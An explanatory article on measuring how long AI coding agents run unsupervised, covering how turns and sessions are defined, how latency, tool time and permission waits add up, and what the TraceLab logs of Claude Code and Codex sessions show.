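# Wall-clock time and active work in measuring how long AI agents run unsupervised

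## What an agent's run time is and why it is reported

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Companies that sell agents and researchers who study them often describe an agent by its run time, which is how many minutes or hours it works before a person steps in. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, goes to lunch, and comes back to a message that the bug is gone. The agent worked for 30 minutes. From this the developer knows that half an hour passed between the request and the reply, but not whether the agent spent that time writing code or waiting for a slow test suite, whether a faster server would have cut it to ten minutes, or how many choices the agent made that the developer would otherwise have had to make.

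Most published run times, and most of the terms used to describe them, come from coding agents. An agent that answers customers' emails runs in the same kind of loop but waits for different things.

### The agent loop

The model only takes in and produces text. Software called the harness runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, the coding agent made by Bolin's employer, OpenAI. The harness sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and the user's message. The model then either replies or requests a tool call, a single action such as reading a file or running a command. If it requests one, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The harness repeats this until the model writes a message without requesting a tool, then ends the loop and returns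 control to the user.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives a short trace in its developer documentation. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts.

1. The model requests a run of the tests. The harness runs them and returns three failures.
2. The model requests the source file and the file of tests, and the harness returns both.
3. The model edits the source file and has the tests run again. All of them pass.
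4. The model writes a one-line message about the fix and requests nothing further, so the loop ends.

Each numbered item is a step, which consists of one call to the model and the tool calls it produces. The trace has four steps and five tool calls, which together make up one turn. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops and returns control to the user. If the user types another request, a second turn begins in the same session, a conversation whose history the agent keeps from turn to turn. A session can stay open for days, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

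The field has not settled on these names. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the logs of coding agents, calls the turn a "request". Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single step, so the trace above counts as four turns, and a user who caps the agent at two turns stops it before it has edited anything. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, also counts one turn per model call. But when Anthropic's researchers publish turn durations, they measure from the user's message to the agent's stop. One source may therefore report ten-second turns and another three-minute turns for the same agent.

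### Start and stop events

A duration is the difference between two timestamps, so measuring one requires choosing which events start and stop the clock. For a turn, the clock usually starts at the user's message, but the stop takes more care to define. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times Claude Code from when it starts working to when it stops, whether it finished the task, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. A 30-minute turn may therefore have ended with a repaired bug, a question about which database the developer meant, or an interruption by a developer who lost patience. Statisticians call an interrupted run censored because nobody observed when it would have ended by itself, so 30 minutes is only a lower bound on how long it would have lasted.

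GitHub's harness has two stop signals. It emits the first whenever the loop ends, which means only that the agent has stopped processing and can take another message. It emits the second only if the model explicitly declares the task complete, which the model often doesn't do in ordinary chat. Autopilot mode is meant for work without a person present. If the loop ends in this mode without the declaration, the harness inserts a message telling the model that it has not marked the task as complete, and the loop starts again.

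That inserted message has the form of a user's message, although no person wrote it. An analyst who starts a new turn at every user message would split one unattended run into two. Claude Code's telemetry, the usage data it can export, could lead to a similar error because, as Anthropic notes, the event for a submitted prompt also appears on turns the software starts on its own.

Counting who started each step can also make a supervised run look unsupervised. A user can type a message while the agent is still working, and Zhu and colleagues explain that the harness delivers it along with the next tool result. They count the next step as started by a tool. A developer could therefore correct the agent several times in half an hour, and the count would still show one uninterrupted loop.

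Some runs may soon have no natural stop event. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report by Wired, describes a mode that OpenAI was testing for Codex in August 2026 but had not rolled out. The agent would create its own follow-up tasks and keep going until someone put it "to sleep". The length of such a run would depend mainly on when its owner ended it.

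### The same afternoon in different units

Suppose the developer with the bug opens a session at 13:00 and closes it at 17:00. The first request, for the fix, takes the agent 30 minutes and 20 steps, one of which includes a 12-minute run of the test suite. At 14:45 the developer asks for an additional test, which takes four minutes. At 16:30 the developer asks for a summary of the changes, which takes one minute.

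| Unit | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | the developer opens the conversation | the developer closes it | 4 hours |
| All three turns, added up | each request arrives | control returns each time | 35 minutes |
| Longest turn | the request for the fix arrives | the agent reports back | 30 minutes |
| Middle turn of the three | the request for a test arrives | the agent reports back | 4 minutes |
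| Average step in the longest turn | the harness calls the model | the step's tool calls have returned | 1.5 minutes |

Every row is correct. From the same log, a salesperson could say that the agent was in use for four hours and an engineer could say that it typically answers in four minutes. But the agent was idle for three hours and 25 minutes of the session. The turn is the most natural of these units for measuring how long an agent goes without a person, because it begins and ends when the person steps in. Anthropic's study uses it, and so does Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a vendor's analysis of Claude Code telemetry, which defines a turn as a sequence of interactions "bounded by human input".

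### Wall-clock, active and unsupervised time

All the figures in the table are wall-clock time, which is the time elapsed between a start event and a stop event, whatever happened in between. Active time is the part of that period spent on work, so the figure means little without a definition of what counts as work. Claude Code can export a counter of active time, which according to Anthropic excludes idle time. The counter includes tool execution and the model's output, with the user's typing and reading under a separate label. On the afternoon above, it might show 35 minutes for the agent and 15 for the developer, or 50 in all. Someone who counts waiting for the test suite as idle time would subtract 12 minutes and report 23 for the agent, which is equally valid under that definition.

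Unsupervised run time is the wall-clock time during which the agent proceeds without human input, whether or not a person is watching. The term is slightly misleading, because a person can watch without giving input, and a log of messages doesn't record whether anyone was watching. A developer who follows each command, ready to stop the agent, and a developer who is at lunch can both leave a log with 30 minutes of no input. Anthropic similarly distinguishes approving actions from monitoring them, and argues that effective oversight requires someone to be in a position to intervene, which is possible without approving every action. A product can also offer both long runs and monitoring. Replit's *Agent 3 Launch* (2025), which announces an agent that builds applications from written requests, offers up to 200 minutes of autonomous work "with Live Monitoring".

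A turn's duration equals the agent's unsupervised run time only if nobody approves or corrects anything during the turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, and the turn's duration includes the wait for an answer. In the tracing format that Anthropic documents, one record gives the wall-clock duration of the whole turn, and records nested within it give the time spent on model calls, tool execution and waiting for permission. Suppose an agent starts at 13:00, asks at 13:05 whether it may run a command, gets the developer's approval at 13:20 and finishes at 13:30. The turn lasts 30 minutes, but the agent worked without input for only five minutes before the request and ten minutes after the approval.

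### Median, percentile and tail

A company with many users must summarise many turns, and the choice of summary matters as much as the choice of unit. For example, if ten turns last 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 30 minutes, the median, or middle value, is 2 minutes. The mean is 5.2 minutes, longer than eight of the ten turns, because the 30-minute turn raises it.

Percentiles generalise the median. The 90th percentile is the duration that nine in ten turns do not exceed, which is 6 minutes here. The few longest durations form the tail, which can grow much longer without changing the typical turn. If the longest turn had lasted 90 minutes instead of 30, the mean would rise to 11.2 minutes, but the median and the 90th percentile would stay the same.

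The 99.9th percentile is the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Ten turns are too few to estimate it, and even among 10,000 turns, only about ten exceed it. Figures of this sort are still common in discussions of autonomy, and Anthropic reports the 99.9th percentile for Claude Code alongside the median. An "up to" figure, such as Replit's 200 minutes, gives a maximum but does not show how many runs come close to it.

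Rare turns can be important. In the example, the longest of the ten turns accounts for 30 of the 52 minutes that the agent ran. Whether it is better to look at the typical turn or the typical minute depends on what one wants to know.

### From run time to autonomy

Run time is popular partly because it is easy to collect. Claude Code and Codex log every session by default, with a timestamp on each event, as Zhu and colleagues describe. Subtracting one timestamp from another gives a duration, and nobody has to read the code or judge its quality. Run time is also easy for people outside the field to understand, since they know how long half an hour is, while few of them could say whether 400 tool calls is a lot.

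Run times in minutes also look comparable, because the unit is the same for every product and every year and two figures can be put side by side without further explanation. Readers may even compare them with a model's time horizon. That is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a stated probability, and it does not measure how long the model runs.

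People infer that an agent that runs longer is more autonomous. Replit lists longer run time among its agent's "major upgrades to autonomy". It also claims that the new agent is ten times more autonomous, which the Marketing AI Institute traces to run time alone, about 20 minutes for the previous version and over 200 for the new one. Jellyfish Research declines to define autonomy and studies it through the longest 1% of turns. Anthropic is more careful and calls turn duration an "imperfect proxy for autonomy", but it also treats the longest turns as a sign of where autonomy is heading.

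Anthropic uses "autonomy" somewhat informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. A highly autonomous agent decides for itself what to do and how to do it. Duration is not part of this definition, so inferring autonomy from run time requires an argument with two steps.

First, minutes have to track work done, and they may not, for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic points out that a more capable model could do the same work faster, and that subagents, which are helper agents working in parallel, also shorten a turn. It sells a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. A developer who turns it on gets a shorter run from the same model on the same bug, but it would be odd to call the agent less autonomous. Similarly, a slower test suite lengthens the run even when the agent does the same work.

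Second, the amount of work an agent does has to rise with the number of decisions it makes on its own. Suppose a developer tells an agent to rename a function in 400 files, following a fixed rule, and to run the tests after each one. That is a lot of work and might take hours, but the developer made nearly all the decisions in the first message. Another agent, told only that the application is slow, has far more latitude, yet it might take only two minutes to decide to delete a database index and rewrite a query.

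## How the minutes of one run add up

Whether minutes track work depends on what fills them. The harness goes through the same cycle at every step, and each part of the cycle takes time for reasons of its own. For a turn of N steps in which nothing overlaps, the duration T is a sum:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(q_i+f_i+\frac{n_i}{v_i}+x_i+h_i+p_i+r_i\right)$$

| Term | What takes the time in step i | Who mainly controls it |
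|---|---|---|
| q | The request queues for a free server | The provider |
| f | The server reads the prompt and sends the first token | The provider, though longer prompts take longer |
| n/v | The model writes n tokens at a decode speed of v tokens per second | The model determines n, the provider determines v |
| x | The tool calls run | The user's machine and outside services, though the model picks the calls |
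| h | The harness assembles the prompt and starts the tools | The harness's developer |
| p | The agent waits for permission | The user |
| r | The harness retries a failed request, or the agent sleeps on purpose | The provider for retries, the model or harness for sleeping |

The formula also works for agents that don't write code, but x is then time spent on other things, such as loading a slow web page or running a database query.

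### Where each part comes from

A user's machine usually can't measure time in the queue separately from the time the model spends reading the prompt. A logged time to first token includes both, so an analyst who uses it should set q to zero. The wait can be long because the harness sends the whole conversation again at every step. In *tok/s Is the Most Deceptive Performance Metric in Agentic Scenarios*, a developer analyses 30 days of personal coding logs. Prompts had a median length of 50,000 to 120,000 tokens, depending on the model, and were often 100 to 600 times as long as the output. On the developer's own workstation, the median time to first token was one second, but one call in ten took more than 27 seconds.

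Decode speed depends heavily on who runs the model. The same developer ran the same GLM-5.3-Flash weights through two providers and got 70 tokens per second from one and 20 from the other, with the wait for the first token included in the time. The slower figure comes from only 53 calls. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises a more consistent speed than the standard service, "even during peak demand", which implies that runs on the standard service can also take longer when demand is high.

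Harness overhead is usually the smallest term, but the harness also affects the other terms, for instance by taking more screenshots than the model needs. The developer site Tenten reports an OpenAI result on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, in which a newer model finished 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. The newer model also had an updated harness, so, as Tenten points out, the speedup can't all be attributed to the model.

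Retries happen when the provider's servers are overloaded or when the user has sent more tokens per minute than the provider allows. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a guide for developers, explains that the company's client library then retries up to twice by default, after a delay set by the server. An agent may also wait deliberately. For example, after deploying a website, it might wait ten minutes before checking whether the site still works. If it uses a sleep command to wait, the log will contain a ten-minute tool call, which should be counted in either x or r but not in both.

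With so many parties involved, it is hard to know in advance how long a run will take. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the duration of subtasks can't be predicted reliably for scheduling, because server load, throttling, retries and slow tools all affect it. Models are also bad at estimating their own run time, because they answer with the time a human engineer would need. *SquidAgent* instead has the model predict its number of output tokens, which it estimates much better. That prediction replaces only the n/v term, and the paper acknowledges that it misses the time spent on tools.

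After a run, the accounting is much easier. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation of Claude Code's telemetry, the trace of a turn gives each model request's duration including retries, time to first token, output tokens and number of attempts. For a request that succeeds at the first attempt, the generation time is the duration minus the time to first token, and the decode speed is the output tokens divided by the generation time. Harness overhead is what remains of the turn after subtracting everything else. A plain sum of the records would count some minutes two or three times, because the record of a tool call already contains its permission wait and its execution, and the records of a subagent sit inside the tool call that launched it.

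### One run under four conditions

Suppose a turn has 40 steps. In each step, the model takes 3 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second. Over the whole turn, the agent makes 36 one-second tool calls and runs a five-minute test suite four times. The user has approved everything in advance, no request fails and the harness overhead is negligible.

- Generation takes 40 × 500 ÷ 50 = 400 seconds.
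- Waiting for first tokens takes 40 × 3 = 120 seconds.
- The short tool calls take 36 seconds.
- The test runs take 4 × 300 = 1,200 seconds.

The total is 1,756 seconds, or about 29 minutes, of which the tests take 68% and generation takes 23%. The assumed generation speed is realistic, because Goedecke, in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, puts Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 65 tokens per second in normal use.

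If the developer splits up a slow test so that the suite takes 30 seconds instead of five minutes, the turn lasts about 11 minutes. If the suite still takes five minutes, the turn lasts about 39 minutes when the provider serves the model at only 20 tokens per second, and about 25 minutes when decoding is 2.5 times faster than in the original run.

In all four cases, the agent reads the same files, makes the same edits and runs the same tests in the same order, but the longest turn lasts three and a half times as long as the shortest.

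### Tools and subagents in parallel

The sum overstates the duration if some of the work overlaps. An agent can request several tool calls at once or hand parts of a task to subagents, and then only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general formula:

$$T=\max_{p}\sum_{o\in p}t(o)$$

Here p is any path from the start of the work to its end in which each operation o needs the output of the one before it, and t(o) is the time o takes. The path with the largest total time is the critical path. Operations off that path add to the run's cost but not to its wall-clock time.

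Suppose the four test runs in the example check independent parts of the program, and the agent starts them together, with everything else unchanged. They now take five minutes instead of 20, and the turn takes about 14 minutes instead of 29. Because the agent has to wait for the slowest run, speeding up only three of them would not shorten the turn. If one run took eight minutes, the turn would take about 17.

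*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that direct other agents, measures the time saved as the total duration of all model and tool calls divided by the wall-clock time. In the example, this ratio would be about 2, because the calls total 29 minutes and the run took 14. An analyst who summed the calls without accounting for overlap would report a run about twice as long as it was.

Waiting for the slowest worker adds time even when the workers are equally fast on average. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) describes a tutoring system in which three agents work on each question in parallel. On a standard service tier, each agent had a median response time of about 3 seconds, but the median time for all three to finish was 4 seconds, because one of them was often slower than usual. The added delay was smaller on a priority tier, where response times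 varied less.

Parallel work can even lengthen a run. Each subagent may have to rediscover what the main agent already knew, and somebody has to reconcile the results if, say, two subagents gave the same function different names. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend running subtasks in parallel only if the slowest one, plus the time for rediscovery and reconciliation, takes less time than doing them all in sequence. For example, two subtasks of six and five minutes take 11 minutes in sequence. In parallel they take six, but three minutes of rediscovery and three of reconciliation bring the total to 12. Their system reduces both delays by giving each subagent a copy of the main agent's conversation and a list of shared conventions. Across nine tasks, it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, and its work was the best overall of the systems they compared.

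### How much a faster model shortens a run

Let g be the share of a run that the model spends generating, and suppose generation becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same. The rest of the run, a share of 1 − g, takes as long as before, and the generating part shrinks to g/s. Therefore

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}}=(1-g)+\frac{g}{s}$$

This is Amdahl's law. It also covers slower generation (s below 1) and applies to any other part of the run. In the example, tests that run ten times faster reduce the duration to 0.32 + 0.68/10 = 0.39 of the original, which gives the 11 minutes found above.

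Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6, which generates output up to 2.5 times as fast, is a convenient example because it changed only the speed. GitHub's *Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 is now in preview* (2026) promised the same intelligence. Anthropic notes that Fast Mode mostly increases output tokens per second rather than shortening the time to first token, so g should include only the 400 seconds of generation. The new duration is then 0.77 + 0.23/2.5 = 0.86 of the old, or 25 minutes instead of 29. With the 30-second tests, generation makes up 59% of the run, and Fast Mode shortens it from 11 minutes to about seven. Customers could reasonably judge the same product differently depending on how long their tests take.

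Anthropic has since withdrawn this option for Opus 4.6, and requests for it now run at standard speed. As of November 2026, Anthropic offers fast mode in Claude Code for newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, again at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports token generation up to eight times as fast as in that model's standard mode. At that speed, the 29-minute run would take about 23 minutes. Infinitely fast generation would save less than one minute more, because the tests, the short tool calls and the waits for first tokens take 22.6 minutes.

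One published test suggests that when there is less waiting, generation takes up most of a run. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could run up to 14 times as fast as standard, at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that this made whole runs 5.6 times as fast on GDP-Val, a benchmark of knowledge-work tasks, using the Codex harness. If generation was 14 times as fast, the rule implies that it took up about 88% of the original run time. A smaller speed-up would imply a larger share. Cerebras makes the chips and ran the test itself, and may have picked tasks that suit them, but the result is plausible for tasks without a slow test suite. For other work, g has to be measured in developers' logs or on benchmark tasks.

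The rule has two limits. First, it assumes the model stays the same. Goedecke notes that an earlier fast option from OpenAI ran at over 1,000 tokens per second but used a smaller, less capable model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. A different model may take different steps, in which case s no longer describes the whole change.

Second, the rest of the run may change. The developer with the 30 days of logs also compared a small model on a workstation with the same model on Cerebras' servers. The advertised speed was nearly 15 times the workstation's, but the measured decode speed was only 6.6 times as high, and the advantage fell to 3.5 times once the wait for the first token was included. The agent also went through its loop so quickly that it sent about 865,000 tokens in 65 seconds. This exceeded the provider's limit of 450,000 per minute, so the provider refused further requests, and work stopped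 after about three minutes with the task unfinished.

### Longer runs without more ability

Run time doesn't measure autonomy. The longest run in the example, at 39 minutes, was the one on the slowest server, and its developer could make it longer still by adding tests that check nothing. A company could likewise raise its published figure, without making its agent more capable, by serving the model more slowly or running subagents one after another. Such factors affect the figure even when no one is trying to inflate it, and Anthropic acknowledges that elapsed time depends on the model's speed and the user's computing environment.

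Better models can also take less time. Tenten relays OpenAI's results on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, in a version that simulates delays. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Ranking the two by run time would put the weaker model first. Cerebras reports a larger gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode needed 11 hours to answer them all, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed 78, with comparable accuracy. These are totals for a batch of questions, not single unattended turns, but the difference in time doesn't mean Fable 5 was seven times as autonomous.

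Part of the difference in length between short and long runs may come from users' choice of speed setting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for interactive work, such as live debugging, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where the extra speed isn't worth the higher price. If users follow this advice, short runs will come disproportionately from fast mode and long runs from standard speed.

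An analyst with full traces can correct for much of this by recalculating every run with the same decode speed and the same time per test run, which would give the four versions of the example equal durations. A reader who has only the published number of minutes can't make this correction.

### Three meanings of active work

A simpler correction is to subtract the waiting and report only active time. But "active" can mean at least three things.

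Active work can mean the time the model spends generating, which in the original run is 400 seconds, or 6.7 minutes. Someone who also counts the time to first token, because the server is busy reading the prompt, would get 8.7 minutes.

Active work can mean any time when either the model or a tool is busy. By this definition, the full 29.3 minutes count, because at every moment a server is handling a request or the user's machine is running something. The definition excludes time spent waiting for a person but still counts the slow test suite.

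It can also mean that a choice is being made. Suppose ten of the 40 steps settle something the developer would otherwise have to decide, such as whether to fix a function or replace it. The other 30 are routine, such as opening the next file or running the tests again. Ten steps of ten seconds each come to 100 seconds, or 1.7 minutes. This meaning is the closest to autonomy, but it can't be measured by timing alone, because somebody has to judge which steps contain a real choice.

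| Version of the run | Wall-clock time | Model generating | Model or tool busy | Choice being made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.3 min | 6.7 min | 29.3 min | 1.7 min |
| 30-second tests | 11.3 min | 6.7 min | 11.3 min | 1.7 min |
| 20 tokens per second | 39.3 min | 16.7 min | 39.3 min | 4.2 min |
| Decoding 2.5 times faster | 25.3 min | 2.7 min | 25.3 min | 0.7 min |

Every column varies. The test suite doesn't affect generation time or choice time, but both depend on decode speed, so the same ten choices take anywhere from 40 to 250 seconds. Only the number of choices stays the same, which is the reason for counting them instead of timing them.

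Claude Code's active-time counter, `claude_code.active_time.total`, mostly follows the second meaning, but its total fits none of the three because it also includes the time the user spends typing and reading. Filtering by Anthropic's label "cli" gives the agent's share, which is the time when the model or a tool is busy. On the original run, that share should come to about 29 minutes, including the 20 minutes of tests. A ten-minute sleep command would presumably add ten more, since it is also a tool call.

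Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it charges for agents that it hosts. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, a session costs $0.08 per hour on top of the tokens, and this fee applies only while the session's status is "running". Waiting for the user's next message or for approval of a tool call is free. A customer whose agent spent 20 minutes of running time on tests would pay just under three cents for that time, whether or not the agent made any decisions during it.

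## Timed logs of developers' sessions

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Washington released TraceLab, a collection of logs from about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions. The researchers recorded the sessions in their own lab while using the agents for everyday research and programming. Both tools timestamp every event automatically, so the roughly 350,000 steps in the logs show how agents spend their time in ordinary use rather than on set tasks. Before the release, a program removed the text of messages, commands and files, so readers can see how long a command ran but can't tell whether it was necessary.

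The sample is narrow, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns reflect their own projects and habits. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has since published a larger pool of 8,058 sessions from 52 users, with logs up to July 2026. This pool expands the earlier collection, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a separate study would be. Its most common models are Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer and faster models have since overtaken.

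### From timestamps to three kinds of time

The log records when the user sends a message, when the model produces output and when a tool returns its result. The researchers calculate three kinds of time from these events.

- Human time runs from the last event of any kind to the next user message.
- Generation time runs, within each step, from the latest input (a user message or a tool result) to the model's last output.
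- Tool time is how long the harness reports that a call ran. If it reports nothing, tool time runs from the call to its result.

Suppose a developer sends a request at 13:00:00. The model starts a test run at 13:00:12, the result arrives at 13:05:12, and the model finishes its closing message at 13:05:20. The developer sends the next request at 13:45:20. This gives 20 seconds of generation, five minutes of tool time and 40 minutes of human time.

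The turn in this example lasts five minutes and 20 seconds. SyFI Trace Atlas, an earlier version of the website, measures a turn from the user message that prompted the response to the model's last output before the next turn. If the developer interrupts the agent, the measurement ends at the last output. The turn durations therefore include censored runs, with nothing to distinguish them from finished ones.

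The shares of the three kinds of time add up to 100.4% for whole sessions and 100.8% for turns, which contain no human time by this definition. SyFI TraceLab explains that tool calls can overlap with each other and with generation, so the sums count some minutes twice.

Some time also falls into no category. In the later pool, the shares within turns add up to only 98.7%, perhaps because Codex's reported tool times leave out delays before and after a command. A total close to 100% therefore doesn't prove that there was little overlap, since uncounted delays can offset the overlap.

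### Idle time and the choice of cutoff

Over whole sessions, the June logs consist almost entirely of waiting for the human.

| Treatment of gaps between turns | Human | Generation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gap counts in full | 92.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| No gap counts for more than one hour | 64.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% |

The average session lasted 8.2 hours, and the agent was busy for about 40 minutes of that. But the median session lasted only 5.1 minutes and had no human time, because it consisted of a single turn. The 92.3% is a share of all sessions' combined hours, and a few sessions left open for days dominate that total. The researchers label human time "human thinking", although much of it must have been sleep, meetings and other work.

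The one-hour limit in the second row relates to the cost of running models. Providers cache a processed conversation for a limited time so that the next step doesn't have to process all of it again. In the logs, almost every step that came right after a pause of more than an hour had to reprocess the whole conversation. An hour is therefore a sensible limit for estimating server costs, but it has no particular connection to when a developer stopped working.

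The limit matters so much because a few very long gaps make up most of the idle time. For the later pool, SyFI TraceLab reports a median gap of 86 seconds. About 4% of gaps exceed an hour, but they account for about 90% of all human time. The longest lasted about 31 days before the developer resumed the session.

Other cutoffs give quite different results for the same pool:

| Treatment of gaps between turns | Human share |
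|---|---|
| Count every gap in full | 91.6% |
| Cap each gap at one hour | 64.3% |
| Leave out gaps longer than one hour | about 53% |
| Cap each gap at five minutes | about 37% |
| Leave out gaps longer than five minutes | about 20% |

SyFI TraceLab publishes the first two figures, and the other three follow from its distribution of gaps. For example, a five-minute cap on gaps reduces human time from about 55,000 hours to about 3,000, while generation and tool time still total about 5,000 hours.

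The agents did the same work in every row, but the developers seem to be the bottleneck when there is no cutoff, and the agents seem to be when the cutoff is strictest. It is hard to say which cutoff is right because a developer who has been silent for ten minutes may have left or may be reading a long list of changes before replying. Turn durations mostly avoid this problem because the clock stops before the gap begins.

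### Typical turns and long turns

The June logs contain 2,783 hours of turns. Overall, tools account for more of this time than generation, but the split is very different in a typical turn.

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Share of all turn time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole turn | 4.3 min | 38 s | 6.4 min | 43.9 min | 100% |
| Generation | 1.7 min | 28.8 s | 3.7 min | 13.6 min | 41.0% |
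| Tools | 2.5 min | 0.3 s | 2.3 min | 34.4 min | 59.8% |

In half of all turns, the tools ran for 0.3 seconds or less, so nearly all of the developer's wait was for the model. Tools can still take up most of the total time because a few turns contain very long tool calls. Generation time is still longer than tool time at the 90th percentile, but at the 99th, tool time is two and a half times as long as generation time.

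The researchers ranked the turns separately for each row, so the figures in the 99th-percentile column may come from different turns. The turn with 34.4 minutes of tool time, for example, may have had only one minute of generation. This is why the column's 13.6 minutes of generation and 34.4 minutes of tools add up to 48 minutes, more than the 43.9 minutes for the whole turn. The medians don't add up either, since 28.8 and 0.3 seconds make about 29 seconds and the median for the whole turn is 38. Only the means and the shares add up, apart from differences due to overlap and rounding.

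The later pool has the same pattern with somewhat shorter turns. The mean turn lasts 3.7 minutes, the median 26 seconds and the 99th percentile 37.1 minutes. Tools account for 61.0% of the time and generation for 37.7%.

### Waiting on running commands

Zhu and colleagues found that about 61% of tool calls take less than a second and together account for about 1% of tool time. The roughly 4% of calls that last over a minute account for about 85% of it. Making every quick file search instantaneous would therefore hardly shorten the agents' runs, while one slow build can determine how long a turn lasts.

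Long calls account for more of the tool time in Claude Code, where calls over a minute make up 92% of it, than in Codex, where they make up 61%. Part of the difference probably comes from the way Codex handles slow commands. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that a command that takes longer than about one second continues in the background. The model then checks on it with write_stdin, a tool that can send text to a running command but that the model mostly uses to wait. A ten-minute build may therefore appear in the log as one short call followed by many waits of less than a minute each.

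In the June logs, write_stdin accounts for 315 of the 418 hours of Codex tool time that have two timings, or about three quarters. The main tool for starting commands was called three times as often but accounts for only 98 hours. Despite the name write_stdin, Codex spends most of its tool time waiting for programs to finish, not typing into them.

To find out how long a command took, an analyst has to follow it from the call that started it to the wait that returned its final result. Zhu and colleagues did this and found that Python scripts made up 10.0% of the programs that Codex ran but 35.7% of the run time. For Claude Code, they made up 3.7% of the programs but more than half of the run time.

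The figure for Claude Code is less certain than the one for Codex. Claude Code usually chains several programs together in one command, and the log has only one duration for the whole chain. The researchers could therefore time only commands that run a single program, which are 15% of Claude Code's commands and 71% of Codex's. The logs also don't contain the commands themselves, so it is unclear whether the scripts were training models, processing data or running tests. A research lab probably runs more long experiments than a company that maintains a website, where agents might spend their tool time on builds instead.

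### Waiting for the user within a turn

Some of the recorded tool time is spent waiting for the user. Claude Code uses the AskUserQuestion tool to ask the user a question and the ExitPlanMode tool to present a plan for approval. The harness treats both like any other tool, so if the user takes an hour to answer, the log shows an hour-long tool call.

This makes a large difference. The later pool contains 3,089 hours of tool time, and SyFI TraceLab breaks it down by tool:

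| What the agent was waiting for | Hours | Share of tool time |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands, including checks on running ones | 1,748 | 57% |
| An answer to a question | 664 | 21% |
| Approval of a plan | 239 | 8% |
| Subagents in Claude Code | 80 | 3% |
| All other tools | 358 | 12% |

Questions and plans together account for about 900 hours, or 29% of tool time. The 672 calls that presented a plan averaged 21 minutes each, far longer than most commands. Broad categories can easily hide this. On a page that groups tools by purpose, SyFI TraceLab lists an "Other" category with only 4.3% of the calls but 968 hours, and the question and plan tools could account for nearly all of that time.

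If the 900 hours count as human time, the agents spent about 18% of all turn time waiting for a person. Tools then take up about 53% of the remaining time and generation 47%, which are much closer than the published shares of 61.0% and 37.7%. The June logs must contain such waits too, but their total length is unknown.

The correction also affects how to interpret the longest turns, because time spent waiting for an answer isn't unsupervised run time. Some turns at the 99th percentile may be long only because the developer was away and hadn't seen the agent's question.

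The 80 hours for subagents pose a similar but smaller problem. The main agent's log counts a subagent's whole loop as one tool call, so some of this tool time is time another model spent generating output.

### The gap around Codex tool calls

An agent may also have to wait for permission to run a command. These waits are harder to find because the logs don't keep a record of approvals. For Codex, however, many tool calls have two timings. End-to-end time runs from the moment the model issues the call to the moment the log records the result, and internal time is how long the harness reports that the command itself ran. The researchers calculate the gap between them for each call:

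$$R=\max(0,\;T_{\text{end-to-end}}-T_{\text{internal}})$$

If a developer takes 15 minutes to approve a command that then runs for four seconds, the end-to-end time is 15 minutes and four seconds, the internal time is four seconds, and the gap is 15 minutes.

In the June logs, 253,391 calls, or 87% of all Codex tool calls, have both timings. Their gaps total 77.8 hours, or 18.6% of the end-to-end time. In the later pool, the gaps total 129.7 of 598.6 hours, or 21.7%, according to SyFI TraceLab.

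These figures are only an upper bound on the time Codex spent waiting for approval, because the gap also includes the time it takes to start a shell, schedule the call and return the output. SyFI TraceLab also points out that Codex rounds internal times to whole seconds. A command that ran for 0.3 seconds may therefore have an internal time of zero, in which case its whole run time counts as part of the gap.

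But such small delays can't explain most of the total. In the later pool, nine in ten calls have a gap of 0.31 seconds or less, so these calls can account for at most about 26 of the 130 hours. The other hundred hours or so come from the tenth of calls with the longest gaps. Calls to the tool that starts commands, where approval waits would appear, account for 109 of the 130 hours. The researchers suspect that approvals are the cause, but a slow automatic approval check would look the same in the logs as a developer who is away.

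The gap also makes the two harnesses harder to compare. TraceLab uses the internal time as tool time whenever it is available, so a 15-minute approval wait in Codex is usually missing from tool time, although it still lengthens the turn. Claude Code's logs have fewer internal timings, so the same wait is more likely to count as tool time. Some of the difference between the two agents' tool times may therefore come from how tool time is measured.

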